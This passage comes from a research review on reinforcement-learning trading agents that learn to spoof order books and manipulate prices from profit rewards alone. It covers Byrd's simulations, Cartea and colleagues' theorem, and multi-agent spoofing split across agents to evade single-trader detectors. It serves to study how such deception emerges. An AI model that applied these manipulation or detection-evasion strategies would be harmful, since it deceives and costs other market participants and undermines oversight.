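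The detector responds to more than cancellation, though. If the 500 zero-intelligence traders worked as described in 2019, they cancelled an order almost every time they acted. If the detector had treated frequent cancelling as spoofing, it would have raised far more than 36 false alarms.

### What the agent could see and do

The learning agent's view of the market consisted of yes-or-no answers to up to seven questions:

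- Does it hold shares?
- Was the price favourable when it bought them?
- Is the price favourable for buying now?
- Would selling now reach its profit target?
- Would selling now exceed its maximum loss?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it placed them?

Seven such answers allow at most 128 states. They don't include whether buy orders outweigh sell orders in the order book, or the fact that some traders read the book.

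In each state the agent could choose from up to six actions. It could buy a fixed quantity immediately, bid for a fixed quantity slightly below the market, sell all its shares, cancel its open orders, replace its open bids with new ones near the current price, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss in dollars when it sold, minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. The agent could therefore recover the charges for placing and cancelling bids only through a better sale.

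Before training an agent, Byrd wrote two fixed policies that used these states and actions to check that both honest trading and spoofing could be profitable.

| Situation | Honest policy | Spoofing policy |
|---|---|---|
| No shares, no open orders, favourable price | Buy | Buy |
| Holds shares, neither profit target nor loss limit reached, no open orders | Do nothing | Bid below the market |
| The same, but with bids open and the market has moved | Cancel the bids | Replace the bids near the new price |
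| Holds shares, profit target reached, no open orders | Sell | Sell |
| Holds shares, loss limit reached, no open orders | Do nothing | Sell |
| No shares, bids still open | Cancel the bids | Cancel the bids |

The honest policy never places a waiting bid, so its cancel instructions are only a precaution. The spoofing policy sells even when its bids are open, then cancels them. Over 100 simulated days, the honest policy made an average of $517 a day and the spoofing policy $48,627. The detector's average score was 0.000 for the honest policy and 0.842 for the spoofing policy. This test was slightly harder than the first because the detector had not trained on either policy, but both spoofing programs followed the same five-step plan.

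### Learning without waiting orders

Byrd's first learning agent could take only three of the six actions: buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. It could not place a waiting bid or cancel one. He trained it for ten simulated days, measured its profit over the next ten, and repeated this ten times for each of five ways of exploring.

The learning rate α fell as the agent repeated an action in a given state. The first time, α was 1, so the result completely replaced the starting estimate. The second time it was a half, then a third, and so on down to a tenth, where it stayed. Early trades could therefore change the table quickly, and later ones made smaller adjustments.

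Four of the five versions made between $382 and $482 a day. The fifth, which used Boltzmann exploration with rewards in plain dollars, lost $58 a day. Byrd suspected that large early rewards had distorted its choices. This is likely because the formula makes the agent e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to choose one action over another if its estimate is $100 higher, so a single lucky sale can effectively end exploration. When he scaled the rewards down, the same method made $405 a day. It also settled on a strategy sooner than the others, and it lost money on only 5% of days, by an average of $195. He used this version in the remaining experiments.

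The detector's average score for the three-action agent was practically zero, because an agent that cannot place waiting orders has nothing to cancel. The agent's profit is the useful result, because it shows that a learner could make money honestly in this market, and roughly how much.

### Learning with all six actions

Byrd then gave an agent the full set of states and actions and trained it in the same way. He fixed the distance of its waiting bids from the best price and repeated the experiment with six bid sizes. The detector's average score across the six sizes was 0.755, close to its score of 0.842 for the fixed spoofing policy.

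The table gives the average daily profit in dollars for the trader under test and for each class of trader around it. The fastest book-reading trader, which has the shortest delay to the exchange, has its own column.

| Trader under test | Its own profit | Each of the nine slower book-reading traders | Fastest book-reading trader | Each value trader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
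| Fixed honest policy | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 | −30 | 55 |
| Three-action learner | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Original scripted spoofer | 88,985 | −267,769 | −15,494 | 1,011 | 3,661 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Six-action learner, bids of 750 shares | 23,644 | −118,565 | 63,851 | 466 | 1,493 |
| Bids of 1,000 | 100,450 | −293,520 | 20,455 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
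| Bids of 1,250 | 119,480 | −499,619 | −73,265 | 1,875 | 7,025 |
| Bids of 1,500 | 120,997 | −546,697 | −101,012 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| Bids of 2,000 | 96,195 | −614,292 | −143,260 | 2,523 | 8,627 |
| Bids of 2,500 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

With bids of 1,500 shares, the six-action learner made about 300 times as much as the three-action learner and 36% more than the original scripted spoofer. With larger bids, its profit fell even though the book-reading traders' losses kept growing. It also had rare but catastrophic losing days, which Byrd thought happened when somebody filled its spoof orders. That would help explain the fall in profit, since an accidental purchase of 2,500 shares does more damage than one of 1,500. His closing comparison of all the agents lists only the 2,500-share result, $61,764, which is about half of the learner's best profit.

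### Where the money went

The learner received only a small part of what the book-reading traders lost. The figures appear to be averages per trader, because multiplying each by the number of traders in its class makes the gains and losses cancel to within a few hundred dollars in every row except the last, where the gap is under $1,000. With bids of 1,500 shares, the ten book-reading traders together lost about $5.02 million a day. The learner received $0.12 million of this, or 2.4%, while the value traders received about $1.03 million and the zero-intelligence traders $3.87 million. The traders it misled lost about $41 for every dollar the learner made, and about $114 when the bids were 2,500 shares.

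Byrd suggested that the other traders benefited because the book-reading traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. His figures do not support this well. When nobody was spoofing, nine of the ten book-reading traders were already losing money, and the tenth made only about $2,000 a day, or $2 for each of the other 1,000 traders. Ending that exploitation could not have earned each zero-intelligence trader thousands of dollars. These traders more likely sold to misled buyers at inflated prices and bought shares back when the price fell.

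The earlier study of trading speed helps explain why the fastest book-reading trader did so much better than the others. Byrd and colleagues simulated 600 days with ten book-reading traders at random distances from the exchange and no spoofer. The nearest made $2,681 a day on average, the second nearest lost $3,297 and the furthest lost $24,474. Being first mattered more than the delay itself. In the spoofing experiment, the fastest trader even profited from small spoof orders of 750 shares, making $63,851, more than the spoofer, perhaps because it bought ahead of the other misled traders and sold to them.

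These profits are measured in money, and trading only moves money between traders. They cannot show whether spoofing also prevented worthwhile trades, a harm that Wang and Wellman did measure.

### How independent was the discovery?

Byrd concluded that the agent had "inadvertently learned to maximize profit by spoofing". Its reward had no term for spoofing, it saw no examples of it, and the only initial bias in its table of estimates was a slight one toward doing nothing.

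But Byrd had chosen the states and actions so that a spoofing strategy could be written in them, and had proved this by writing one. The action that replaces open bids with new ones is especially helpful. Because the state includes whether the market has moved, the agent can use this action for the fourth step of the spoof, in which the bids have to follow the price. With separate actions, it would have had to learn to cancel and bid again in the right order. Byrd also set the size and distance of the bids, so the agent only had to learn which of six actions to take in each of a limited number of states. While it was still choosing almost at random, it would have bid below the market about one time in six when it was holding shares, so it would soon have spoofed by chance.

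Byrd's design made spoofing easy for the agent to find, but the agent could also have used the same actions honestly. If it had placed and moved its bids only when it held no shares, it would have been trading normally. A developer who had never heard of spoofing might well have provided the same six actions.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained a spoofer by reinforcement learning in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, but their agent had much less to discover. Each time the agent entered the market, the program automatically placed a bid for 200 units just below the best bid, along with an order to sell one unit. The agent learned only what price to ask for that unit. The experiment can therefore show how profitable spoofing becomes when a learner optimises it, but not whether a learner would start spoofing without help.

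It is unclear whether Byrd's agent was really spoofing. He explicitly equated spoofing with a high detector score, which depends only on the type and direction of the agent's actions. He did not publish the table of Q-values, which would show directly whether the agent bids while holding shares and sells before it cancels.

The profits are stronger evidence. The six-action learner made far more than either honest trader, and the book-reading traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, as they did against the programs written to spoof. Raising the bid size from 750 to 1,000 shares more than quadrupled the learner's profit, which is consistent with the scripted spoofer experiments, where larger bids drew a stronger reaction from the book-reading traders. It is hard to think of an honest strategy that would produce the same pattern.

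In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) later described the agent as discovering spoofing "in the presence of order book aware traders". That accurately describes the 2022 market, but Byrd did not run the more direct test described earlier, which would have meant retraining the agent among traders who ignore the book.

The comparison between the two learners also does not show which of the extra actions mattered. In *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, Byrd (2025) wrote that an agent will learn to spoof if it is allowed to cancel orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, gives the condition as being able to both place and cancel limit orders. This is closer to what the experiment compared, because the three-action learner could do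 neither. The experiment had no agent that could place waiting bids but not cancel them. Such an agent might still have pushed the price up, but it would have risked having to buy the shares when the price came back down.

The size of the profits is the result least likely to carry over to real markets. The book-reading traders could not change their strategy, even while each was losing half a million dollars a day. Real traders would have stopped reading the book, or run out of money, long before the end of the experiment. In Wang and Wellman's 2017 simulation, adding a spoof raised the spoofer's profit only slightly. Byrd's market also had no market maker. Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was much less profitable when a market maker kept plenty of orders close to the fundamental value, and that a spoofer needed to act more often to succeed there.

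None of this undermines the central finding about what the reward favours. After ten simulated days of training on profit alone, an agent with no information about other traders' beliefs came to make its money the way a spoofer does. If its profits did depend on how the book-reading traders reacted, its bids were deceptive signals in Skyrms's sense. A developer could have produced this agent without wanting it to spoof or knowing that it did.

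### Deep learning and several learners

A table with at most 128 states is far simpler than the systems a trading firm would use. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can use exact prices and other continuous measurements instead of yes-or-no answers. In 2024, William Warlick, with Byrd as his faculty mentor, repeated the experiment with an agent of this kind. He reports in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* that it too learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders. In one example, it trained for 45 simulated days and then remained profitable over five days of testing.

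But Warlick's agent also "often learned to act profitably without spoofing". He thought this was because the network could pick up other patterns, such as the behaviour of a market maker. This is an important qualification to the 2022 result, because an agent given only a few yes-or-no conditions has few ways to make money and may be more likely to spoof than one with more information. The report does not give the share of agents that spoofed or compare their profits with those of the other agents, so it is unclear how much the extra information reduces spoofing.

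Warlick also tried several learning agents that told one another about their trades before sending them to the exchange, as different desks of a large firm might. They could remain profitable, and they made spoofing much harder to detect. One agent could place the misleading bids while another sold the shares. Neither agent's record would contain the full pattern, so a detector would have to examine combinations of agents. With ten connections to the exchange there are 1,023 possible combinations, and with 20 there are more than a million. Warlick describes this as a problem for detection, and does not show that the agents had learned to divide a spoof between them.

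In the 2025 simulation paper, Byrd presented a new simulator that replays real Nasdaq orders and lets simulated traders interact with them. He wrote that researchers have used it to study deep learning agents "spontaneously learning to spoof a market", though his experiments in the paper are about ordinary trading. They show that the background market matters a lot. Simple strategies such as reading the order book lost money against the real orders, but they tend to do well in older simulators, where a random process keeps pulling prices back towards an average. Byrd left markets with several agents learning at once to future work.

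## When spoofing is the most profitable policy

Byrd's experiment showed what one learner did in one simulated market, but not whether spoofing was the best strategy available or just one that the agent came across. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas modelled a market maker mathematically and found conditions under which its most profitable policy includes spoofing. Under those conditions, an algorithm that finds the most profitable policy will spoof, whichever learning method it uses.

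Earlier models of spoofing usually gave the trader ready-made manipulative actions. Cartea (2020), for example, described an investor who could add spoof bids to ordinary sell orders and who weighed the extra revenue against the expected fine. In the 2023 model, no single action amounts to spoofing and nobody imposes fines.

### A market maker with seven actions

The agent makes one choice per step, for example every second. Its state consists of its inventory and the tilt of the order book. Inventory is the number of units the agent holds, which is negative if it has sold units that it must buy back later. Tilt is based on the volume imbalance at the best prices. The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral otherwise. The ABC book, with 300 shares at the best bid and 500 at the best ask, has an imbalance of −0.25 and is neutral. Another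 bid for 1,000 shares at $10.00 would raise the imbalance to 800 / 1,800, or 0.44, and make the book buy-heavy.

In most states the agent can choose from seven actions:

- buy or sell one unit immediately with a market order,
- place a one-unit limit order at the best bid or the best ask,
- place a large limit order at the best bid or the best ask, or
- do nothing.

Unfilled limit orders disappear before the next step, so the agent never has to decide to cancel one. A trader on Nasdaq can get the same effect by giving an order an expiry time.

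Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as placing a large limit order on one side of the book and, in the next step, a limit order of any size on the other side. An agent that wants to sell would place a large bid and then a sell order.

Here the price is equally likely to rise or fall by one minimum price step, whatever the agent does. The spoof changes only the chance that the agent's next order will fill. In Byrd's market, by contrast, the agent used the spoof to push the price up and then sold with a market order.

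### What a tilted book is worth

Cartea and colleagues measured that chance using Nasdaq data for six stocks from April 2023. They imagined adding a one-unit order to the back of the queue at the best bid or best ask, and checked whether it would have traded before the next step. These are the results for Apple with one-second steps.

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
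| Sell order fills | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |
| Buy order fills | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |

A sell order is almost twice as likely to fill in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one, because more buyers arrive. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy, compared with 0.060 when it was sell-heavy.

The large bid is already gone when the agent places its sell order, but the spoof still works in the model because other traders take time to react. They add their own bids after seeing the large one, which keeps the book buy-heavy for another step. In the basic version of the model, a large order always tilts the book this way.

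The agent's reward in each step is

change in wealth − λ × (inventory after the action)².

The number λ measures the agent's aversion to holding inventory, which exposes it to price changes. The penalty depends on the square of the inventory, so a third unit adds more to it than a second. Wealth includes each unit at the midpoint between the best bid and best ask, so a filled limit order earns half the spread and a market order costs half.

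Suppose the agent holds two Apple shares and the book is sell-heavy. The average spread is 1.167 cents, half of which is 0.584 cents, and λ is 0.01 cents. The expected immediate rewards are

sell order: 0.1048 × 0.584 − 0.01 × (0.1048 × 1 + 0.8952 × 4) = 0.024 cents
buy order: 0.2196 × 0.584 − 0.01 × (0.2196 × 9 + 0.7804 × 4) = 0.077 cents

Buying has the higher immediate reward even though the agent already holds more than it would like, because a buy order is twice as likely to fill. (A third share would also bring penalties in later steps, which these figures leave out.)

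The model assumes that at most one unit of a large order fills, so a large bid has the same immediate reward as a one-unit bid. After a large bid, the book is certain to be buy-heavy in the next step, and a sell order then has a 19.1% chance of filling. After a one-unit bid, the book changes by itself, and a sell order has an average chance of 13.2%.

### The theorem

Let B be the probability that a one-unit buy order at the best bid fills within a step, and S the corresponding probability for a sell order at the best ask. Theorem 1 in the 2023 draft has four conditions, all of which hold for Apple.

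| Condition | Apple, one-second steps |
|---|---|
| S(sell-heavy) < S(neutral) < S(buy-heavy) | 0.1048 < 0.1286 < 0.1910 |
| B(sell-heavy) > B(neutral) > B(buy-heavy) | 0.2196 > 0.1499 > 0.1180 |
| B(buy-heavy) < S(buy-heavy) | 0.1180 < 0.1910 |
| S(sell-heavy) < B(sell-heavy) | 0.1048 < 0.2196 |

The theorem also assumes that the spread and λ are above zero, that the agent gives some weight to future rewards, and that the algorithm finds the optimal policy.

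Under these conditions, if an agent holds units and the book is sell-heavy, there is a range of λ for which the optimal policy is to spoof by placing a large bid and then a sell order. If an agent owes units and the book is buy-heavy, there is a range for which the optimal policy is to spoof by placing a large sell order and then a bid. In a neutral book, the theorem guarantees such a range for an agent that holds units, an agent that owes them, or both. The agent completes the spoof over one range of λ if its large order has not filled, and over another, possibly overlapping, range if it has.

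The first two conditions give the agent a reason to tilt the book, because a buy-heavy book helps sellers and a sell-heavy book helps buyers. The third ensures that the agent finishes the spoof, because once its large bid has made the book buy-heavy, selling is easier than buying and it has no reason to keep bidding. The fourth gives it a reason to start, because a bid is more likely to fill than a sell order in a sell-heavy book. An agent that does not mind inventory too much will therefore begin with a bid. For an agent that owes units, the third and fourth conditions swap roles.

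A further test shows which agent spoofs in a neutral book. It is the agent that holds units if

B(neutral) − S(neutral) > γ / (1 + γ) × [B(sell-heavy) − S(buy-heavy)].

The left side is the immediate advantage of starting with a bid, and the right side is the later advantage of having made the book sell-heavy instead. For Apple the left side is 0.0213 and the right side is at most 0.0143, so an agent that holds Apple shares will spoof in a neutral book for some values of λ.

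García Arenas's doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), gives a later version of the theorem with two more conditions. A large order must make the intended tilt more likely, and the two highest fill probabilities, B(sell-heavy) and S(buy-heavy), must be close to each other. If bids filled very easily in a sell-heavy book and sell orders were hard to fill everywhere, an agent with little aversion to inventory might prefer to leave the book sell-heavy and keep placing one-unit bids. The 2023 draft assumed that a large bid would be the best choice for some values of λ, while the thesis allows for the possibility that it never is. For Apple, the two probabilities differ by 0.029, within the 0.036 that the condition allows.

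### Inventory and the spread

For an agent that holds units, the preferred action changes in a fixed order as λ rises. It goes from a one-unit bid to a large bid, then to a large sell order, a one-unit sell order and finally a market order to sell. Some of these stages may be missing. Spoofing starts in the second stage, where the agent risks buying another unit to make a sale easier in the next step.

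When λ is close to zero, inventory hardly matters, and the best policy for Apple in the basic model is to alternate between large buy and sell orders, with each order tilting the book in favour of the next. On average, 20.5% of these orders fill. An agent limited to one-unit orders would do best by always choosing the side more likely to fill, and about 18.2% of its orders would fill. Spoofing therefore raises trading income by about 13%. If a unit is one share, this is worth less than $3 over the six hours of trading that the data cover each day, which is tiny compared with the gain of Byrd's agent.

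Cartea and colleagues also prove that an agent with a strong enough aversion to inventory will not spoof while it holds or owes units. This guarantee has little practical use. For Apple, their formula applies only when λ is more than about nine times the spread, and they note that a market maker will trade only if λ is several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread. Spoofing probably stops at a λ well below the guaranteed level, but the formula does not give that value.

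A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, and with no spread the agent would not spoof. Limit orders would then earn nothing and market orders would cost nothing, so the agent could get rid of unwanted units immediately. But in this model only the ratio of λ to the spread affects the agent's policy, because doubling both doubles every reward. Halving the spread therefore has the same effect as doubling λ, and it shrinks the range of λ that leads to spoofing without eliminating it. The average spread for Cisco was only 0.5% above the minimum price step, and Cisco still met the conditions in the 2023 draft.

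### Spoof orders meant to be filled

A spoofer normally hopes that nobody will fill its spoof orders. To see whether this was true of their agent, Cartea and colleagues compared how much it could expect to earn after its large bid filled and after it did not. For an agent that holds two units, a fill is better if

half the spread > 5λ + γ × [V(buy-heavy, 2 units) − V(buy-heavy, 3 units)].

The left side is what the agent earns when the bid fills. On the right, 5λ is the immediate increase in the penalty as the squared inventory rises from 4 to 9, and the rest is the future cost of holding a third unit.

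They tested this with data for Amazon and Cisco, using five-second steps and a sell-heavy book. With Amazon's data, the agent preferred to have its large bid filled whenever spoofing was optimal. With Cisco's, it preferred a fill when λ was low, but over a range of higher values it still spoofed and preferred no fill.

Spoofing can therefore benefit the agent in two ways, depending on its aversion to inventory. If the agent is mainly trying to reduce its inventory, the large bid makes it easier to sell what it already holds, and a fill is undesirable because it adds inventory. If the agent has little aversion to inventory, it aims to buy at the bid and then sell at the ask, earning the whole spread. The large bid helps with both the purchase and the sale, since it can buy a unit and also makes the next sale more likely.

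An order that the agent prefers to have filled does not fit the usual idea of spoofing. In slides from February 2024, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, 2024) began to call the whole pattern "quote-based manipulation" and kept "spoofing" for cases where the agent prefers no fill. The distinction could matter legally, because an agent that prefers a fill does not obviously intend to cancel the order before it fills.

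García Arenas argues that the second motive differs from ordinary market making, which also consists of buying at the bid and selling at the ask. Only one unit can fill, so a large bid earns no more directly than a one-unit bid, and the agent's only reason to choose the large one is to tilt the book. This is close to the test for intention that Ward and colleagues proposed. If the book were certain to become buy-heavy anyway, a one-unit bid would be just as good for the agent, so the agent intends the tilt. However, the argument depends on the model's one-unit limit. A real market maker might place a large bid because it is willing to buy a large amount.

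### Six Nasdaq stocks

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions of Theorem 1 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, with time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. They report that all 18 combinations meet the conditions, but strictly, Tesla with one-second steps does not. Its buy orders had a 26.60% chance of filling in a neutral book and 26.61% in a buy-heavy one, while the theorem requires the first number to be higher. A difference this small could easily be measurement error.

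The 2025 version adds the condition that the two highest fill probabilities be close, which is harder to meet. García Arenas lists one failure, Microsoft with half-second steps. But the probabilities in the thesis imply two more, Apple with half-second steps and Microsoft with one-second steps. The results in the thesis appear to come from the 2023 test, which used a slightly weaker version of the condition.

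Spoofing can still be optimal in markets where the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. Cartea and colleagues also computed the optimal policy directly for all 18 combinations, using two values of λ, 0.01 and 0.001 cents, or about a hundredth and a thousandth of Apple's spread. Every policy spoofed when simulated, and agents that started with no inventory went through at least 24 spoofing sequences on average in 50 steps. These results give better evidence than the theorem does that spoofing is optimal for realistic values of λ, although the count includes sequences that began with no inventory, which the theorem does not cover.

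### What the model leaves out

Cartea and colleagues calculated the best policy for a single agent without training one, using an algorithm that is given all the probabilities. A Q-learning agent can find the same policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate falls in the right way, but with limited training it may learn a worse one. In the model, better training would not remove the problem, because it would bring the agent closer to the best policy, which involves spoofing.

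Cartea and colleagues also relax their assumption that a large order always tilts the book. In a second version, a large bid may fail to make the book buy-heavy, and the book is then equally likely to end up neutral or sell-heavy. They prove that spoofing is still optimal for some values of λ if the large order makes the book more likely to reach the intended state, and less likely to reach each of the other states, than it would be without the order.

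The theorem applies only if the large order succeeds more than 60% of the time for Apple with one-second steps, and more than 94% of the time for Cisco. Cisco's threshold is higher because its book goes from one extreme to the other in only about 3% of steps, and a failed spoof has to move the book that far even less often. Spoofing might still be optimal below these thresholds.

A more serious problem is that the large order fills too easily. Cartea and colleagues point out that few traders sell into a buy-heavy book, so a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy should rarely fill. But the model assumes that other traders have not yet reacted, so the bid fills as often as a one-unit bid would have before the tilt. This makes a big difference when λ is close to zero. If large orders in Apple stock filled at the lower rates for the tilted books they create, only about 11% of the alternating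 orders would fill, compared with 18.2% for an agent that never placed a large order. Alternating would then earn less than honest trading. Spoofing to reduce inventory might survive the change, because an agent with that motive does not want its large order to fill.

The one-unit limit also protects the agent from the main danger of spoofing, which is that the whole order gets filled. With average queues at Apple's best prices, a real spoofer would have to bid for more than 600 shares to make the book buy-heavy, and could end up buying all of them. García Arenas simulated a version in which two units could fill and found that spoofing was still optimal for some values of λ, but that risk is still far smaller than the risk of having the whole order filled.

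The thesis again uses simulations with Amazon and Cisco data to test a price that tends to rise and orders at three price levels. Spoofing was optimal for some values of λ in both cases. In the 2023 draft, an agent with only 30 steps to trade also spoofed, mostly when its inventory was close to zero.

Other traders don't learn in any of these versions. The fill probabilities come from a market in which many large orders were presumably genuine, and they stay the same even if the agent places a large order every second. Traders would eventually stop following a signal that was false too often, as in the earlier example with the 40% threshold. García Arenas acknowledges that the probabilities could change as traders adapt, and that the market might not settle afterwards. The conditions would then have to be rechecked with the new probabilities.

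The probabilities may also overstate how strongly traders react to a spoof. A buy-heavy book often appears when there is good news, and the same news brings in buyers who may not have looked at the book. A spoofer can make the book buy-heavy but can't produce the news. In the Nasdaq data, sell orders fill more often when the book is buy-heavy, but this doesn't establish that a spoofer could cause them to fill more often.

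### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also put two of these agents in the same market, one with λ of 0.01 cents and the other with 0.001 cents, which makes it less averse to inventory. A large order from either agent tilts the book for both. If they place large orders on opposite sides in the same step, the book changes as if neither had done so. The agents do not compete to fill the same orders.

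In the first set of simulations, each agent used the policy that would have been best if it were alone. In the second, each started with that policy and kept learning through Q-learning. The agents took random actions less often over time, and training ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 steps. The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 one-second steps with Amazon's data. The more averse agent's number comes first.

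| | Both start with no inventory | Both hold 4 units | One holds 4 units, the other owes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 25.2 and 29.3 | 14.9 and 18.5 | 14.8 and 18.8 |
| Together, fixed policies | 27.0 and 29.6 | 17.1 and 19.0 | 17.5 and 19.4 |
| Together, still learning | 22.5 and 29.2 | 12.7 and 19.3 | 12.0 and 18.2 |

The first row differs from the published table, which seems to have these numbers in the wrong columns. The published table gives the more averse agent two different scores, 14.78 and 18.52, for the same task, starting alone with four units. Assigning the first three numbers to this agent and the last three to the other removes the contradiction for all six stocks.

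The order of the columns affects the conclusions. Cartea and colleagues wrote that when both agents started with the same inventory and fixed policies, a second agent reduced the amount of spoofing. With the columns rearranged, each agent spoofed slightly more in Amazon shares than it did alone. One likely reason is that an agent can exploit a tilt the other has created, which Cartea and colleagues call riding the other's spoofing sequences.

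The clearest effect of further learning appeared with half-second steps. When both agents started with four units of Amazon, the more averse agent averaged 1.2 spoofing sequences in 50 steps and the other averaged 15.2. With Cisco, the more averse agent stopped spoofing while the other averaged 14.9 sequences. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one agent leaves the spoofing to the other and benefits from it, so that their large orders do not cancel out. In these simulations, the agents never placed large orders on opposite sides in the same step.

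This can happen without either agent knowing that the other exists, as each sees only its own inventory and the imbalance in the order book. Cartea and colleagues do not report profits, so it is unclear whether the agent that stopped spoofing was better off. Both agents began with policies that already spoofed, so the simulations do not show that two agents learning together would discover spoofing from scratch.

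As with Warlick's agents, a detector that examines one trader at a time would miss part of this behaviour, because an agent that profits from another agent's spoofs without spoofing itself places only ordinary orders.

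## Other deception that agents have learned from reward

The agents described so far misled other traders with limit orders. If they did so because their reward depended on how others reacted, agents with other ways of influencing people should learn to mislead too. Researchers have tested this with agents that could move a published price, push up a market price with their own trades, or set the tone of social media posts. Others have trained language models to win over an audience or to bargain. Most of these agents learned something harmful, but some of the evidence is weaker than you would think from the headline numbers, and not all of it is about deception.

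### Moving a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published number, such as an average of recent trading prices, that determines how much certain contracts pay. A trader who holds such contracts can profit overall from trades that lose money if those trades move the benchmark far enough.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a trader in a simulated market that could gain both from its trades and from other holdings whose value depended on the benchmark. The trader followed a zero-intelligence strategy in some simulations and learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning in others. All the other traders used zero-intelligence strategies. The manipulator earned less from trading and much more from the benchmark than it did in a market without manipulation, and the traders' combined gains from trading fell. *An Agent-Based Model of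 Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had found the same pattern with a manipulator that did not learn.

Although the market worked less well, the people trading in it were better off in total. Suppose, for example, that manipulation reduces the traders' combined gains from trading by $200 but makes the manipulator's contracts worth $3,000 more. The traders are then $2,800 better off as a group. But somebody outside the market holds the other side of those contracts and loses $3,000, so the overall loss is $200.

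It is harder to say who was deceived. Zero-intelligence traders rely on their own estimates of value, so the benchmark could not have misled them. The outsider loses $3,000 because the contract pays according to a formula, and would lose just as much after learning what the manipulator had done. Someone who used the benchmark to value the asset would be misled, but the manipulator earns nothing from that mistake. The contract formula explains the manipulator's behaviour without anyone's beliefs having to change, so the behaviour does not count as deception under Fallis and Lewis's test.

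### Profiting from its own effect on the price

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave their agent no outside holdings. It had to start and finish each round holding nothing, so on average it could profit only from how its own trades moved the price.

A round has 21 steps, and in each step the agent can buy or sell up to 15 units. Every trade affects the price in two ways. A temporary effect, proportional to the size of the trade, makes a large purchase more expensive and a large sale less profitable. A permanent effect changes the price for all later trades. For a trade of v units, the permanent change is

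0.0001 × v^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far, so many small purchases push the price up much further than one large sale pushes it down.

Suppose the agent buys 0.07 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units in the last step. Its purchases raise the price by 0.00153, and it pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price. The temporary effect takes 0.00042 off the price of the final sale, so the agent sells at 0.00111 above the starting price. It makes 0.00036 on each unit, or about 0.0005 in total.

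The agent did not have these formulas. Its only inputs were its inventory, the current step and the price. It trained for 500 rounds with a deep learning method that can choose any quantity. By the end of training, it was buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with programs that knew the correct formulas but had to estimate the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders. They also calculated two plans using the true numbers. One was the best plan their optimiser could find, and the other was limited to one buying speed and one selling speed. They tested each method on 1,000 new rounds at three levels of volatility, which is the size of the random price changes. The table gives the average profit per round in ten-thousandths, with an asterisk if it was statistically significant at the 5% level. The two rows for estimated numbers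 are averages over 100 repetitions and have no asterisks.

| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised plan, true numbers | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Two-speed plan, true numbers | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| Optimised plan, numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimised plan, numbers estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learning agent, 500 rounds | 5* | 5* | 11 |

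At the lowest volatility, the program with 5,000 orders estimated the numbers well and earned more than the agent. At a volatility of 0.003, the agent did better even though the program had ten times as much data. With 500 orders, the program lost heavily at every volatility level, because its estimates were often far from the true numbers and led it to costly plans. At 0.003, for example, one estimate of the exponent in the permanent effect was 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. The comparison is not quite even, since the agent could experiment with round trips while the program saw only steady purchases.

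No method made a significant profit at a volatility of 0.0168, which Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated from trading in Microsoft shares. The two plans with the true numbers are still profitable on average, but random price changes make the profit hard to detect. If the agent's strategy earns 0.0005 a round, it would need about 30,000 rounds before its average profit was two standard errors above zero. A real trader would find such a strategy hard to learn and hard to distinguish from luck.

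It is also unclear how well the agent's Q-values captured the later effects of its trades. In the published formula, the reward for each step is the price multiplied by the quantity, minus the temporary cost. Purchases count as positive quantities, so the formula treats buying as income. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The immediate reward explains the direction of the agent's trades but not their size. An agent that took the largest immediate reward for 20 steps and then had to close its position would also trade in one direction and reverse at the end, but it would trade the maximum of 15 units at any price above 0.009. This agent made smaller trades as training went on.

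Nobody in this model can be deceived, because there are no other traders and the price follows a formula. In a real market, a purchase moves the price partly because other traders think the buyer may know something, so an agent that exploited this reaction would be misleading them. Tsaknaki and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta that is closer to such deception. A genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by selection and mutation, found a pump-and-dump pattern in a simulated market with traders who followed price trends. In a pump and dump, a trader drives up the price of something it owns and then sells it.

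Every trade in the 2026 model is genuine, and the agent never cancels an order. Spoofing may require the ability to cancel orders, but an agent can manipulate a price without it.

### Setting the tone of social media posts

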